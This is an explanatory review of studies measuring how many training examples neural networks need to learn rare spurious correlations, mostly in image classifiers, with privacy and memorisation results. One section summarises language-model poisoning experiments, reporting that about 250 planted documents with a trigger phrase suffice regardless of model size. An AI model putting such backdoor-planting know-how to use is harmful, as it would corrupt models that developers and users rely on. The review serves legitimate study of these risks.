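# How many examples a neural network needs to learn a rare spurious correlation, and what changes that number

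## What a rare spurious correlation is and how the question arose

A spurious correlation is a link in the data between a feature and a label that the feature does not cause. Image classifiers are programs that learn from labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows. They pick up spurious correlations easily because ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label. A spurious correlation is rare when it appears in only a very small part of the training set, from one picture to about a hundred among tens of thousands. In 2022 researchers began to measure how many such pictures a neural network needs before it learns the link.

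Much of this work goes back to a face classifier described in *Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019). Leino and Fredrikson trained the network on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs of public figures. One training photograph of Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, had a distinctive pink background. They computed which regions of a picture counted most towards the answer "Tony Blair", and found that it was his face in three photographs from outside the training set but the pink background in that training photograph.

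They were studying privacy and building a membership inference attack, a method for working out whether a particular record was in a network's training data. A network that relies on an odd feature of one training picture reveals that it was trained on that picture. They did not test the network on pictures of other people in front of pink backgrounds. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) later wrote, in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, that the classifier gave a higher likelihood of "Tony Blair" to all images with pink backgrounds. This is a reasonable guess, but the original figure shows only the result for the one photograph. Evidence that a link learnt from one picture carries over to others came from later experiments.

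The photograph was also less rare than it sounds. In their main experiments, Leino and Fredrikson had a face dataset of 1,140 photographs of five people and used a quarter of them, 285, for training. If the network in the illustration had the same split, the pink background appeared in about one in 285 of its training photographs. The face network classified 99.3% of its training pictures correctly and 82.9% of new ones. A gap that large is a sign of overfitting, which means that a network fits peculiarities of its training set that do not hold elsewhere.

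Such a correlation can arise without anyone making a mistake. Leino and Fredrikson imagine a set of celebrities who each wear sunglasses in 10% of their photographs, and a training sample in which one of them happens to wear them in 30%. A network trained on that sample may learn to treat sunglasses as evidence of that person. A feature that appears in only one training picture is certain to be correlated with a label by accident, because it occurs with exactly one label.

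### Widespread and rare correlations

Yang and colleagues put the idea formally. A picture x combines an invariant feature, which determines the label, with a spurious feature, which does not:

x = Φ(x_inv, x_sp)

Φ is whatever function combines x_inv and x_sp into a picture, and x_sp = 0 means the picture has no spurious feature. The spurious pattern is the difference that the feature makes to the picture, Φ(x_inv, x_sp) − Φ(x_inv, 0). The correlation is rare when almost all training examples have x_sp = 0.

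Most earlier research dealt with the opposite situation, and its standard dataset is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so they could choose how often each type of bird appeared on each background. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The smallest of the four combinations, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. A network trained in the usual way, to minimise its average error, reached 97.3% accuracy on test images overall but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because three species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical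 Ambiguity Sets* (2025) corrects this error in a separate comparison.

In Waterbirds, many pictures fit the spurious correlation and few are exceptions. Over a thousand waterbirds have a water background and 56 do not. The proportions imply that a picture with a water background shows a waterbird about 85% of the time, so the rule "water means waterbird" is useful on much of the data but sometimes wrong. The face data has only one picture that fits the correlation and no exceptions, provided that no one else in the training set has a pink background. The rule "pink means Blair" is then never wrong in training, but it is almost never useful, because it applies to one picture and Blair's face would identify him there anyway. One could therefore expect a network to ignore the rule, but experiments are needed to find out whether networks do.

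The usual remedies for spurious correlations work on groups, where a group is one combination of label and spurious feature. The method of Sagawa and colleagues, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average training loss, a measure of how wrong the network is, with the loss of whichever group is currently worst off:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of the average loss in g

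where θ stands for the network's weights. Combined with a strong penalty on large weights, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%. Reweighting is simpler. As Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, describe it, the trainer divides each example's loss by the fraction of the training set that its group makes up, so that small groups count as much as large ones. They also found that discarding examples from the large groups can work better still.

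All of these need someone to say which group each training example belongs to, which is impossible for a feature nobody has noticed. Even if someone did notice the pink background, the group "other people in front of pink" would be empty, so it would have no loss to minimise and no examples to reweight. The group "Blair in front of pink" would have one member, and reweighting would make that picture count as much as the largest group in the data, strengthening the example that carries the pattern. Discarding examples until the groups were equal would leave one picture in each.

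Group methods can still help when the group labels are inexact or incomplete. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with sex, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the sex label with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right label and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong penalty. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) studies training sets in which only some examples have group labels. On the minority group of Waterbirds, ordinary training was 60% accurate and group DRO with every label was 83% accurate; the paper's own method, with partial labels, scored 18 points lower than group DRO. But someone still has to name an attribute close to the right one, and a stray background in one photograph gives no indication of which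 attribute to name. Group methods also help only to the extent that a group's training examples resemble later ones, and a group with one example has no variety. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy.

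### The networks and the data

A network learns from a training set of labelled pictures, and researchers evaluate it on a separate test set. For each picture, the network computes a raw score z for every class, then uses the softmax function, e^(z_j) / Σ e^(z_i), to convert the scores into predicted probabilities that add up to 1. A pattern can raise the probability of a class from 5% to 30% without changing the network's top answer, so researchers studying rare correlations often examine the probabilities themselves.

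Four kinds of network recur in this report. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) takes a picture as a list of pixel values and passes it through successive layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and typically sets the negative ones to zero. Every pixel has its own weights in the first layer. A convolutional network (CNN) instead slides small filters across the picture, so it applies the same weights at every position. VGG is a family of deep CNNs that stack many layers of small filters; VGG16 has sixteen layers with weights. ResNet is another deep CNN, with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output, which makes very deep versions easier to train.

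The Euclidean norm measures the size of a change to a picture as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. In a picture of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, turning nine black pixels fully white is a change of size 3, and brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 is one of size 2.8. So a faint pattern over the whole picture can be about as large, by this measure, as a bright square in the corner.

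Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, which discourages a network from putting heavy weight on any one feature. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength. Sagawa and colleagues started from 0.0001, the default for the version of ResNet they used, and went up to 1.0 on Waterbirds to stop the network from fitting its training set perfectly.

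The main experiments use three public datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 images of clothing, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each has ten classes, with roughly 5,000 or 6,000 training images per class. One altered picture in MNIST is less than 0.002% of the training set, a far smaller share than the pink background had among the faces. Experimenters add the pattern themselves to pictures in one class, called the target class. This is artificial, but it means they know exactly how many training pictures contain the pattern, which would be very hard to know for an accidental feature of a large collection.

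### February 2022

Two groups posed the question within a week of each other in February 2022. Yao-Yuan Yang and Kamalika Chaudhuri, of the University of California San Diego, wrote the first version of one paper. Chi-Ning Chou of Harvard joined them later, and ICML 2022, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper under Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri. Hartley and Tsaftaris, both of the University of Edinburgh, wrote the other paper, *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022).

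Yang and colleagues came to the question from research on spurious correlations. They argue that it is not very surprising when networks learn a link present in much of the data, and that the open question is what happens when hardly any of the data contains it. They ask how many training points with the pattern "would cause noticeable spurious correlations". They also had the Blair photograph in mind. If a network reacts to pink backgrounds in general, an outsider could show it pictures of other people against pink backgrounds and infer from its answers that the training data included a photograph of Blair against a pink background.

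Hartley and Tsaftaris began with the example of hospital X-ray films. Hospitals often remove patients' names from the films, but the process can fail, and a single film may end up in a training set with the name still on it. A classifier trained on that film might misdiagnose other patients who share the name. Hartley and Tsaftaris thought it more likely that the name would keep the network from fully learning the medical signs it should have used. They compare this to a spurious correlation that occurs only once in the data, and call the name a unique feature, meaning one that occurs in exactly one training example. They modelled their study on earlier work on language models, which can memorise a credit card number or an unusual phrase from their training text.

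Hartley and Tsaftaris use a single example and test whether a network can ever learn the correlation from it, and what makes that more likely. Yang and colleagues increase the number of examples step by step from zero, so only their design can show how the link strengthens as examples are added. Both studies found that networks can learn some patterns from very few examples, between one and three.

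### Few examples or few steps

Learning a link "quickly" can mean learning it from few examples or in few training steps. The question of February 2022 concerns examples. A training step is one adjustment of the network's weights after it processes a small batch of pictures, and an epoch is one full pass through the training set. Sagawa and colleagues trained their Waterbirds networks for 300 epochs in batches of 128, or over 11,000 steps, so each of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land went through the network 300 times. In this literature, "one example" means one distinct picture, however often the network processes it.

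There is also some evidence on training steps. Hartley and Tsaftaris report that, on average, networks memorise a unique feature before overfitting begins, and that stopping training early does not prevent it. For a widespread correlation, Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% after one epoch and 60.0% after 300. This is consistent with a network learning the background first and the exceptions later. But landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in the training set, and a network that favoured "landbird" would also do badly on waterbirds on land.

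The number of examples and the length of training are hard to separate completely. The network sees each planted picture once per epoch, so its total exposure to the pattern depends on both the number of planted pictures and the number of epochs. A network trained for five epochs may need more examples than the same network trained for 300, so counts from two experiments are comparable only if the networks trained for similar lengths of time.

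## How many examples were enough

Three altered pictures were enough for networks to learn the strongest pattern that Yang and colleagues planted, on every dataset they tried, and in their later experiments the number was as low as one. Other patterns needed more, and small squares had almost no effect on the deep networks that classified colour photographs. All these counts come from training sets of a fixed size, so they can't separate the effect of the number of altered examples from the effect of their share of the data. Most of the evidence on that question comes from language models.

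### The patterns and the counts

For each experiment, Yang and colleagues chose a target class and picked n of its training pictures at random. They added the pattern to those pictures pixel by pixel, capping values at the maximum, and trained a network on the whole training set. They then measured the spurious score, which is the fraction of test pictures for which adding the same pattern raises the predicted probability of the target class by more than 0.1. The pattern can change a network's predictions even if it was absent from the training data, so the score may be above zero at n = 0, and learning is measured by the rise above that baseline.

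The experiments used seven patterns. S1, S2 and S3 are small squares in a corner of the picture, in order of strength. R1, R2 and R3 are images of random noise that cover the whole picture, with pixel values from 0 up to 0.25, 0.5 and 1 respectively. Each noise image is fixed, so all the altered pictures in a training set carry the same noise. The seventh pattern resembles the digit one. The first version of the paper calls it Co, and the third version, from October 2022, calls it Inv.

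The first two classes of each dataset took turns as the target: the digits zero and one in MNIST, T-shirts and trousers in Fashion-MNIST, aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10. That makes six combinations of dataset and class. In the first version, n was 0, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100, 2,000 or 5,000 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and went up to 500 for CIFAR-10. The third version also tested n = 1. Fashion-MNIST has 6,000 training pictures in each class, so there the counts correspond to these shares:

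| Altered pictures | Share of the training set | Share of the target class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0017% | 0.017% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.017% | 0.17% |
| 20 | 0.033% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 8.3% | 83% |

The correlation is no longer rare in the last two rows, where the pattern appears in a third or more of the class's training examples. Their scores are useful for comparison.

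For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the network was an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units each. For CIFAR-10 it was ResNet20, although one figure caption in the paper's first version lists ResNet50. Each setting used five networks with different random seeds, all trained for 70 epochs.

### Three examples, then one to three

With R3, the spurious score rose significantly in all six combinations when the number of altered pictures increased from zero to three. Yang and colleagues found this surprising because each training set has at least 50,000 pictures. Over 70 epochs, a network trained on MNIST processes 4.2 million pictures, counting repeats, and only 210 of them carry the pattern.

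The first version therefore claims that networks can learn a rare spurious correlation from "just three" examples. But three was the smallest nonzero number it tested, so the result for R3 is an upper limit, and one or two examples might have been enough. The third version also tested a single altered picture and changed the claim to between one and three. The two versions do not conflict, since the third found an effect in some cases with fewer examples than the first had tested.

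How many examples are enough also depends on the size of the effect being measured. The spurious score measures shifts in probability, and changing the network's answers takes more examples. When Yang and colleagues counted correct answers on test pictures with the pattern added, accuracy began to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered pictures. So a count of three means that three altered pictures are enough to shift the probabilities on a noticeable fraction of test pictures, not that the network will call anything with the pattern a zero.

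The researchers checked whether the result depended on particular choices in the method. Their fixed threshold of 0.1 treats a rise in probability from 5% to 16% like a rise from 80% to 91%, so they also divided the rise by the final probability, and found similar trends. They also compared optimisers, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes to its weights. With three and ten altered pictures, networks trained with Adam, which the main experiments used, were slightly more affected than networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, but both learnt the correlation.

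### The patterns that needed more

The noise images generally scored higher than the small squares at the same n. Yang and colleagues attribute most of this difference to how much a pattern changes the picture, and R3 changes it much more than any of the squares does.

The number of examples needed to learn S3, the strongest of the squares, varied widely between experiments. An MLP could learn it from fewer than 100 altered pictures, and a small CNN on the same datasets needed somewhat more. On CIFAR-10, ResNets and VGG16 did not learn it, and their scores stayed close to zero. A count therefore means little unless the pattern and the network are also specified.

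The number of examples needed also can't be stated precisely, because no test used a count between 20 and 100 or between 100 and 2,000. If a pattern has no clear effect at 20 examples and a clear effect at 100, the number needed could be 25 or 95.

Inv was a different and harder test because, on MNIST with zero as the target class, the planted pattern looks like the main feature of another class. The training set has thousands of ones in which a similar stroke goes with the label "one", and only a few zeros in which it goes with "zero". The networks still learnt to connect the pattern with zero, which suggests that they can learn a rare correlation even when similar strokes usually indicate another class.

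On CIFAR-10, data augmentation, a standard way of giving a network more variety, was a further obstacle. Each time a picture came up in training, the program added a four-pixel border, cut out a random window of the original size, and mirrored the result half the time, which moved the planted pattern along with the picture. The networks learnt R3 anyway, and Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of augmentation does not prevent networks from learning rare spurious correlations.

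The networks probably learnt to connect the target class with bright speckle in general, not the exact noise pattern. The window can sit in 81 positions (nine across and nine down), and mirroring doubles that to 162 versions of each picture. Three altered pictures over 70 epochs make 210 showings, so the noise appeared in its original position, where it always is at test time, only once or twice. Neighbouring pixels in R3 are independent, so noise shifted by a single pixel matches the original no better than fresh noise would, but it still makes the picture brighter and speckled all over. A test with a new noise image of the same strength would show whether the networks learnt this general association.

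Cropping and mirroring can shift a small square slightly, move it to the other side of the picture, or cut part of it off. This could be one reason the squares had so little effect on CIFAR-10, but the networks there also differed from those on MNIST, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

### Changes in the first layer

The spurious score depends only on a network's output. Yang and colleagues also looked for the pattern inside the network by plotting the first-layer weights after training with 0, 10, 100 and 2,000 altered examples. In an MLP, these weights give the importance of each pixel, so they can be shown as an image. Yang and colleagues conclude that a small number of spurious examples is enough to change the weights. The change is still visible when they rescale each image separately to run from 0 to 1.

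A handful of examples can affect what a network learns about the corner of an MNIST picture because, in training, the change to a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. The corners are almost always black, with a value of zero, so ordinary digits hardly change the weights for those pixels. If a square appears in the corner of ten pictures, those ten cause almost all of the change to these weights. The thousands of clean digits seen in between neither strengthen the link nor undo it in those weights. Only a general pressure on all weights, such as weight decay, would weaken it there.

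This reasoning applies less well to noise over the whole picture, because many of the noisy pixels lie where the digits are, and every clean picture also changes the weights for those pixels. The images are also weaker evidence than the scores, because they only show that training changed the first-layer weights, which may not affect the output. None of the images comes from training with fewer than ten altered examples, so they don't test the claim about one to three.

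### Photographs with a natural context

Noise and white squares are unlike the pink background that started this research. For the third version of their paper, Yang and colleagues added an experiment with NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by object and by context, such as grass or dim light. They started with a ResNet50 already trained on other images. They removed all the photographs with one context from the training set, then put some back for one class only. For example, if the context is grass and the class is bicycles, the only grass in the training set is behind a few bicycles.

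They then counted how many test pictures of other classes the network labelled as the chosen class. This count is a stricter measure than the spurious score because the network has to change its answer. They repeated each training run five times and used Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, to compare the counts with those from networks trained without any of the restored photographs.

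Each of the nine trials used a different pair of context and class. Restoring ten photographs caused a significant increase in wrong answers in five trials, and restoring 100 did so in all nine. With dim light as the context, ten photographs were enough for two of the three classes, but bicycles on grass took twenty.

Chance alone is unlikely to produce five significant results out of nine. At the usual 5% level, nine trials with no real effect would produce an average of 0.45 significant results. If the restored photographs were added to the class's other pictures, they also made the class larger, and networks tend to choose larger classes more often. The increase in class size could hardly matter with ten photographs, but it might contribute a little with 100.

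Yang and colleagues describe the ten photographs as less than 0.02% of the training examples. The dataset they used has 55,838 images, and ten is 0.018% of that. But they also report splitting the data 70 to 30 between training and testing. If 55,838 is the size before the split, the training set has about 39,000 images, so ten photographs would be 0.026% of it and 100 would be about 0.26%, whereas the paper reports "less than .2%" for 100. Removing a context would raise both figures slightly. The correlation is rare on either calculation, but the choice of total matters when comparing these percentages with those from other experiments.

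The natural contexts needed more examples than R3 did, though the comparison is loose. The natural-context experiment counted changed answers, which usually take more examples than a shift in probability. But its network had already been trained on other photographs, and had very likely learnt to detect grass and darkness from them. It only had to connect these features with a new label, whereas a network that starts from random weights also has to learn to detect them.

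### Number or proportion

All of these results can be stated as counts or as percentages of the training set. Three pictures in MNIST, for example, are 0.005%. Yang and colleagues use both: they ask their main question about a number of training points, while the linear model in the third version uses a proportion. They also criticise earlier security research for fixing the altered share of the data, often at 0.1%, or 50 pictures in CIFAR-10, because a fixed share does not show when a network begins to be affected.

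These experiments cannot show whether the number of altered pictures or their proportion matters, because they never varied the size of a training set. Within a dataset, doubling the number of altered pictures also doubles their share. Comparing datasets doesn't settle the question either, because their sizes are nearly the same and they use different pictures and networks.

The photograph of Tony Blair, with one pink background among 285 faces, is comparable to one altered digit in MNIST if the number of spurious examples matters, but to about 210 if the proportion matters. The distinction also affects whether collecting more data would solve the problem. If the proportion matters, adding enough clean pictures would make ten stray backgrounds harmless. If the number matters, those ten would stay as harmful as before, and the new pictures could introduce more spurious correlations, as Yang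 and colleagues point out.

Part of the answer depends on how long the network trains. Suppose a training set has N pictures, n of which carry the pattern, and the network trains for E epochs, or T steps in batches of B. Since E = B × T / N, the number of times that the network processes an altered picture is

n × E = (n / N) × B × T

If the experimenter fixes the number of epochs, the total number of times the network sees spurious examples during training depends only on n, the number of those examples, so adding clean pictures does not change it. If the experimenter fixes the number of steps instead, the total depends on the proportion n / N, where N is the size of the dataset, because the network makes fewer passes through a larger dataset. Yang and colleagues fixed the number of epochs.

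Even with the number of epochs fixed, more clean data could weaken the link, because there would be more training steps on clean pictures between one altered picture and the next. Weight decay would have more time to shrink the weights that respond to the pattern, and training on clean pictures would be more likely to change any weights they share with it. The size of this effect has to be measured.

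### Evidence from language models

In the largest experiments on this question, from October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that linked a particular phrase with an abnormal output, and the rest was ordinary text. The models had from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Larger models were trained on more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

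Models of every size learnt the link from 250 planted documents but not from 100. The number needed stayed about the same even though the 250 documents' share of the training tokens fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

In that comparison, the larger models were also trained on larger datasets. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden a real effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text. With model size held constant, the planted documents were about equally effective across this fourfold range of data. This range is much narrower than the one in the main comparison, so the evidence against dilution is strongest up to a factor of about four.

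In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues studied fine-tuning, in which a finished model trains further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. They used a model with 8 billion parameters and varied the amount of clean data over a wider range, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Whether the model learnt the link still depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and the amount of clean data had little effect.

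They also found two conditions in which the number of planted examples alone was not a good guide. The model needed more planted examples when many of them fell into the same batch. They guess that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on planted examples, and that examples in one batch share a step. Timing also mattered, because the link slowly weakened when training continued on clean data only. So clean data does have an effect, at least when it comes after all the planted examples. In a shuffled dataset, planted examples keep appearing until the end of training.

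In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 planted examples had about the same effect when the fine-tuning set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, which the paper describes as consistent with the earlier finding. But *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) proposes scaling exponents that depend on the regime, so one rule may not cover every case.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) argues that diluting planted examples with clean ones can strengthen their effect. Dilution would make no difference if only the number of planted examples mattered, and it would always weaken the effect if only their proportion mattered. In the paper's experiments, clean examples in the same format as the planted ones supported the effect, adding general instructions to them reduced it, and replacing them entirely with general instructions eliminated it. One possible reason is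 that a model that sees many similar examples without the planted feature can learn that the feature makes the difference. Image datasets normally provide plenty of this contrast, since most pictures of the target class do not carry the pattern.

The same paper compares one pass over a large dataset with ten passes over a small one, using the same number of training steps for both. The effect was similar. This suggests that, for those models, repeating an example works about as well as adding a different one. If that were also true of images, three altered pictures over 70 epochs would have about the same effect as 210 different altered pictures over one epoch. The finding that three examples are enough would then be due as much to long training as to how little data a network needs.

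### Why image classifiers may differ

The main reason for caution is that the planted examples push the network to learn in different ways in the two kinds of experiment. In the documents that Souly and colleagues planted, only the phrase predicts the abnormal text that follows. A model that ignores the phrase keeps making large errors on those documents, and each error pushes it towards learning the link between the phrase and the abnormal text. Training on more ordinary text does not help it predict the abnormal text.

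An altered zero in MNIST is still a correctly labelled zero, so the network can recognise it by its shape. Once it does so with confidence, almost no error is left to make it learn the pattern. This may make the size of the training set more important for images than for text. With more clean zeros, a network learns their shape in fewer epochs, so it has fewer chances to learn the pattern from the altered pictures. If so, the number of examples needed would rise as the dataset grows, though perhaps not in proportion. This is only an argument, and networks did learn R3 from three correctly labelled pictures, so the shape of the digit does not completely prevent them from learning the pattern.

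The studies also measured success differently. Souly and colleagues counted a link as learnt when the phrase clearly disrupted the model's output, whereas a spurious score can rise with modest shifts in probability. A hundred documents may have shifted some probabilities without reaching their threshold. The contrast between 250 documents and three pictures is therefore little evidence of which kind of network learns faster. The number of exposures was similar, since 250 documents were each shown once and three pictures were each shown 70 times, for a total of 210. But a planted document has 1,680 tokens on average, and there is no obvious way to convert tokens into pictures.

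### More examples at a constant proportion

In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) instead varied the number of examples while keeping their proportion high. They studied few-shot sound classification, in which a system must recognise new classes from one or five labelled examples of each. They mixed recordings of events, such as a cough or a barking dog, with quieter background sounds from unrelated classes, and kept 16,378 mixtures after checking them by ear.

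In each task, the labelled examples of a class came with backgrounds associated with that class. The system then classified new recordings, which kept the same pairing of events and backgrounds in the matched condition. In the shifted condition, a background could also occur with other classes. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions indicates how much the system relies on the background.

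For most methods, the gap in accuracy between matched and shifted recordings was larger with five examples per class than with one. With one example, a simple method that fine-tunes a classifier on top of a small convolutional network was 60.1% accurate on matched recordings and 53.4% on shifted ones, a gap of 6.7 points. With five, it was 75.8% and 63.1% accurate, a gap of 12.7 points. For prototypical networks, which compare a new recording with the average of each class's examples, the gap grew from 2.3 points to 10.8.

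There were exceptions. With the small network, the gap for the METAL method fell from 4.6 to 4.2 points. With a deeper network, the gap fell from 7.9 to 7.6 points for the ADM method and from 7.1 to 5.4 points for the BPA method.

The additional examples also raised accuracy on the shifted recordings, by almost ten points for the fine-tuned classifier, so the larger gap does not mean that they did harm. The system learnt more about the events themselves, but its accuracy rose more where the background was helpful. Part of the growth in the gap could be because a more accurate system has more accuracy to lose. But the loss also grew as a fraction of the matched accuracy, from 11% to 17% for the same classifier. Abu Ayoub and colleagues write only that additional examples "may reinforce" dependence on the background.

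These correlations are not rare, because every labelled example has one of its class's backgrounds. The experiment suggests that the number of examples can matter even when the proportion stays the same, but it cannot show what a network would learn from three spurious examples among thousands of clean ones.

### An experiment that would separate them

The missing experiment for image classifiers would keep the number of altered pictures fixed and change the size of the training set. It would need only the materials Yang and colleagues already used. One could take random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST with 6,000, 12,000, 30,000 and 60,000 pictures, and add R3 to 0, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 pictures of the digit zero in each. With five networks per setting, that is 120 small MLPs for one pattern. Repeating the experiment with S3 would show whether the answer is the same for a pattern that takes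 more examples to learn.

If the number of altered pictures matters, three should give the same spurious score in the subset of 6,000 as in the full set of 60,000. If the proportion matters, three in 6,000 should give the same score as 30 in 60,000, and a much higher score than three in 60,000. The result may well fall in between, with the number needed growing more slowly than the dataset.

The experimenter would have to run the comparison twice, once with a fixed number of epochs and once with a fixed number of steps. With fixed steps, a network trains on each altered picture ten times as often on the smallest subset as on the full set, so a higher score there could come from repetition rather than dilution. Each training set size also needs its own baseline without altered pictures, because a network with less training data is usually less accurate and may react more strongly to any disturbance.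 Each repeat of the experiment should alter a new random selection of pictures, since a single altered picture might be unusual.

Two ways of adding the clean pictures would also be worth comparing. More clean zeros would reduce the pattern's share of both the target class and the whole dataset, while more clean pictures of other digits would reduce only its share of the whole dataset. The linear model in the third version defines the proportion within the target class. If that is the right quantity, adding zeros should weaken the link and adding other digits should make little difference.

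## When the pattern occurs in a single training example

A correlation is rarest when the pattern appears in just one training picture. Yang and colleagues found that some patterns had an effect even then, but with one example the result also depends heavily on chance. Hartley and Tsaftaris studied only this case in their February 2022 paper and in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, from May of that year (Hartley and Tsaftaris, 2022). A third study, *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, followed in December 2023 (Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023).

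All three examine whether networks "memorise" a unique feature, but the word can mean several things. A network may recall a whole picture, getting that training picture right without having learnt anything it can use on others. It may react to the feature, so that adding the feature to a new picture changes its output. Or it may link the feature to a class, so that adding the feature moves the output towards the label of the one training picture that had it. Only a link to a class is a spurious correlation. In the X-ray example, a network that merely reacts to the name becomes unreliable for other patients who share it, while a network that has linked the name to a class shifts its output for those patients towards the first patient's diagnosis.

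Papers also differ in what they mean by "memorised" and "learnt". *Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025), which studies networks that generate pictures, counts a rare feature as memorised if the network reproduces it only in the class where it occurred in training, such as green only for the digit one. It counts the feature as learnt if the network also produces it in other classes.

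### A score for someone without the training data

Hartley and Tsaftaris designed their score for an outsider who has access to a trained network and suspects that its training data included a certain name. The outsider knows what the name would look like and where it would appear in an image, but does not have the training images, the network's weights or the label of the image with the name. The outsider therefore cannot run the most direct test, which is to retrain the network without that image.

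The outsider starts with out-of-distribution pictures, which come from a dataset unlike the one the network trained on. Hartley and Tsaftaris used greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs for networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they used MNIST digits, resized and given three colour channels. Each picture comes in three versions: clean, with the unique feature added, and with a patch of random pixels the same size as the feature, newly generated for each picture.

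The network processes all three versions, and the outsider compares its predicted probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the classes j, this is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(j) log [P(j) / Q(j)]

It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to the classes that P favours. With two classes and natural logarithms, a change from 50:50 to 60:40 has a divergence of 0.02, and a change from 50:50 to 90:10 has one of 0.51. The score is the difference between two averages over all the pictures:

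M = average D(clean‖with feature) − average D(clean‖with random patch)

The random patches are needed because pasting anything into a picture can change a network's output. A positive M means that the feature changes the output more than an arbitrary patch does, and Hartley and Tsaftaris count this as memorisation. But the divergence is large whenever the probabilities change a lot, whichever class gains, so M can show that a network reacts to the feature but not that it has linked the feature to a class.

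### Results with a letter in the corner

The planted feature was a five-by-five-pixel letter A near the top-left corner of one training picture. Training could last up to 500 epochs but stopped early if the error on separate validation pictures had not improved for ten epochs. The researchers kept the weights from the best epoch.

The most convincing evidence is a small control experiment in the February paper. Hartley and Tsaftaris trained 15 MLPs on unaltered MNIST and 15 on MNIST with the letter added to one randomly chosen image. M was positive for none of the first 15 networks and eight of the second 15. If the letter made no difference, all eight positive scores would fall in the second group only about 0.1% of the time.

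M was below zero in the control networks, so the letter disturbed them less than random patches did. Zero is therefore a strict threshold, and a network could have learnt something about the letter and still have a negative score.

For the main experiments, they planted the letter in 30 different pictures, one per network. They tried only four pictures with DenseNet, a deep CNN in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, because it took a lot of compute to train.

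| Training set | Network | Highest M | Average of the positive scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | MLP | 0.0038 | 0.0013 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MLP | 0.030 | 0.0093 |
| MNIST | Small CNN | 0.073 | 0.012 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small CNN | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small VGG-style CNN | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Most of these effects are small. In the MLP with the highest score on MNIST, the letter caused an average divergence of 0.021 and random patches caused 0.017. The averages in the last column exclude networks with a score of zero or less, so they measure how strong the effect was when it occurred, not how often.

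To test for a link to the class, the May paper adds a score for someone who has the training data and knows the label y of the altered picture:

M_w = average of [log P(y | with feature) − log P(y | with random patch)]

Hartley and Tsaftaris computed it for 100 randomly chosen pictures in MNIST and 100 in CIFAR-10, again with one network for each. In the five strongest cases on each dataset, the average probability of y was four to six percentage points higher with the letter than with a random patch. The link is real but weak, even in these cases. A typical rise of that size would not reach the 0.1 threshold in Yang and colleagues' spurious score.

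The paper is less clear about which pictures this score used. The definition refers to training pictures of class y, but the average probabilities on MNIST were only 0.37 to 0.52, very low for digits that the network had trained on. The appendix describes adding patches to out-of-distribution pictures, which would explain the low values. If the score used those pictures, the letter was raising the probability of the class on unrelated pictures, which is better evidence of a spurious correlation than extra confidence on pictures that already belong to the class.

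### The same picture with a different seed

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the training pictures. Hartley and Tsaftaris trained networks on each of 100 altered pictures with five different seeds. For the same picture, the score was positive in some runs and negative in others, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The score varied far more between seeds than it did when they remeasured one network with new random patches, so measurement error cannot explain the difference.

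A network has some probability of learning the feature from one example, and a single training run provides little evidence about that probability. An auditor who finds nothing in one network can't conclude that another network trained on the same data would also be safe.

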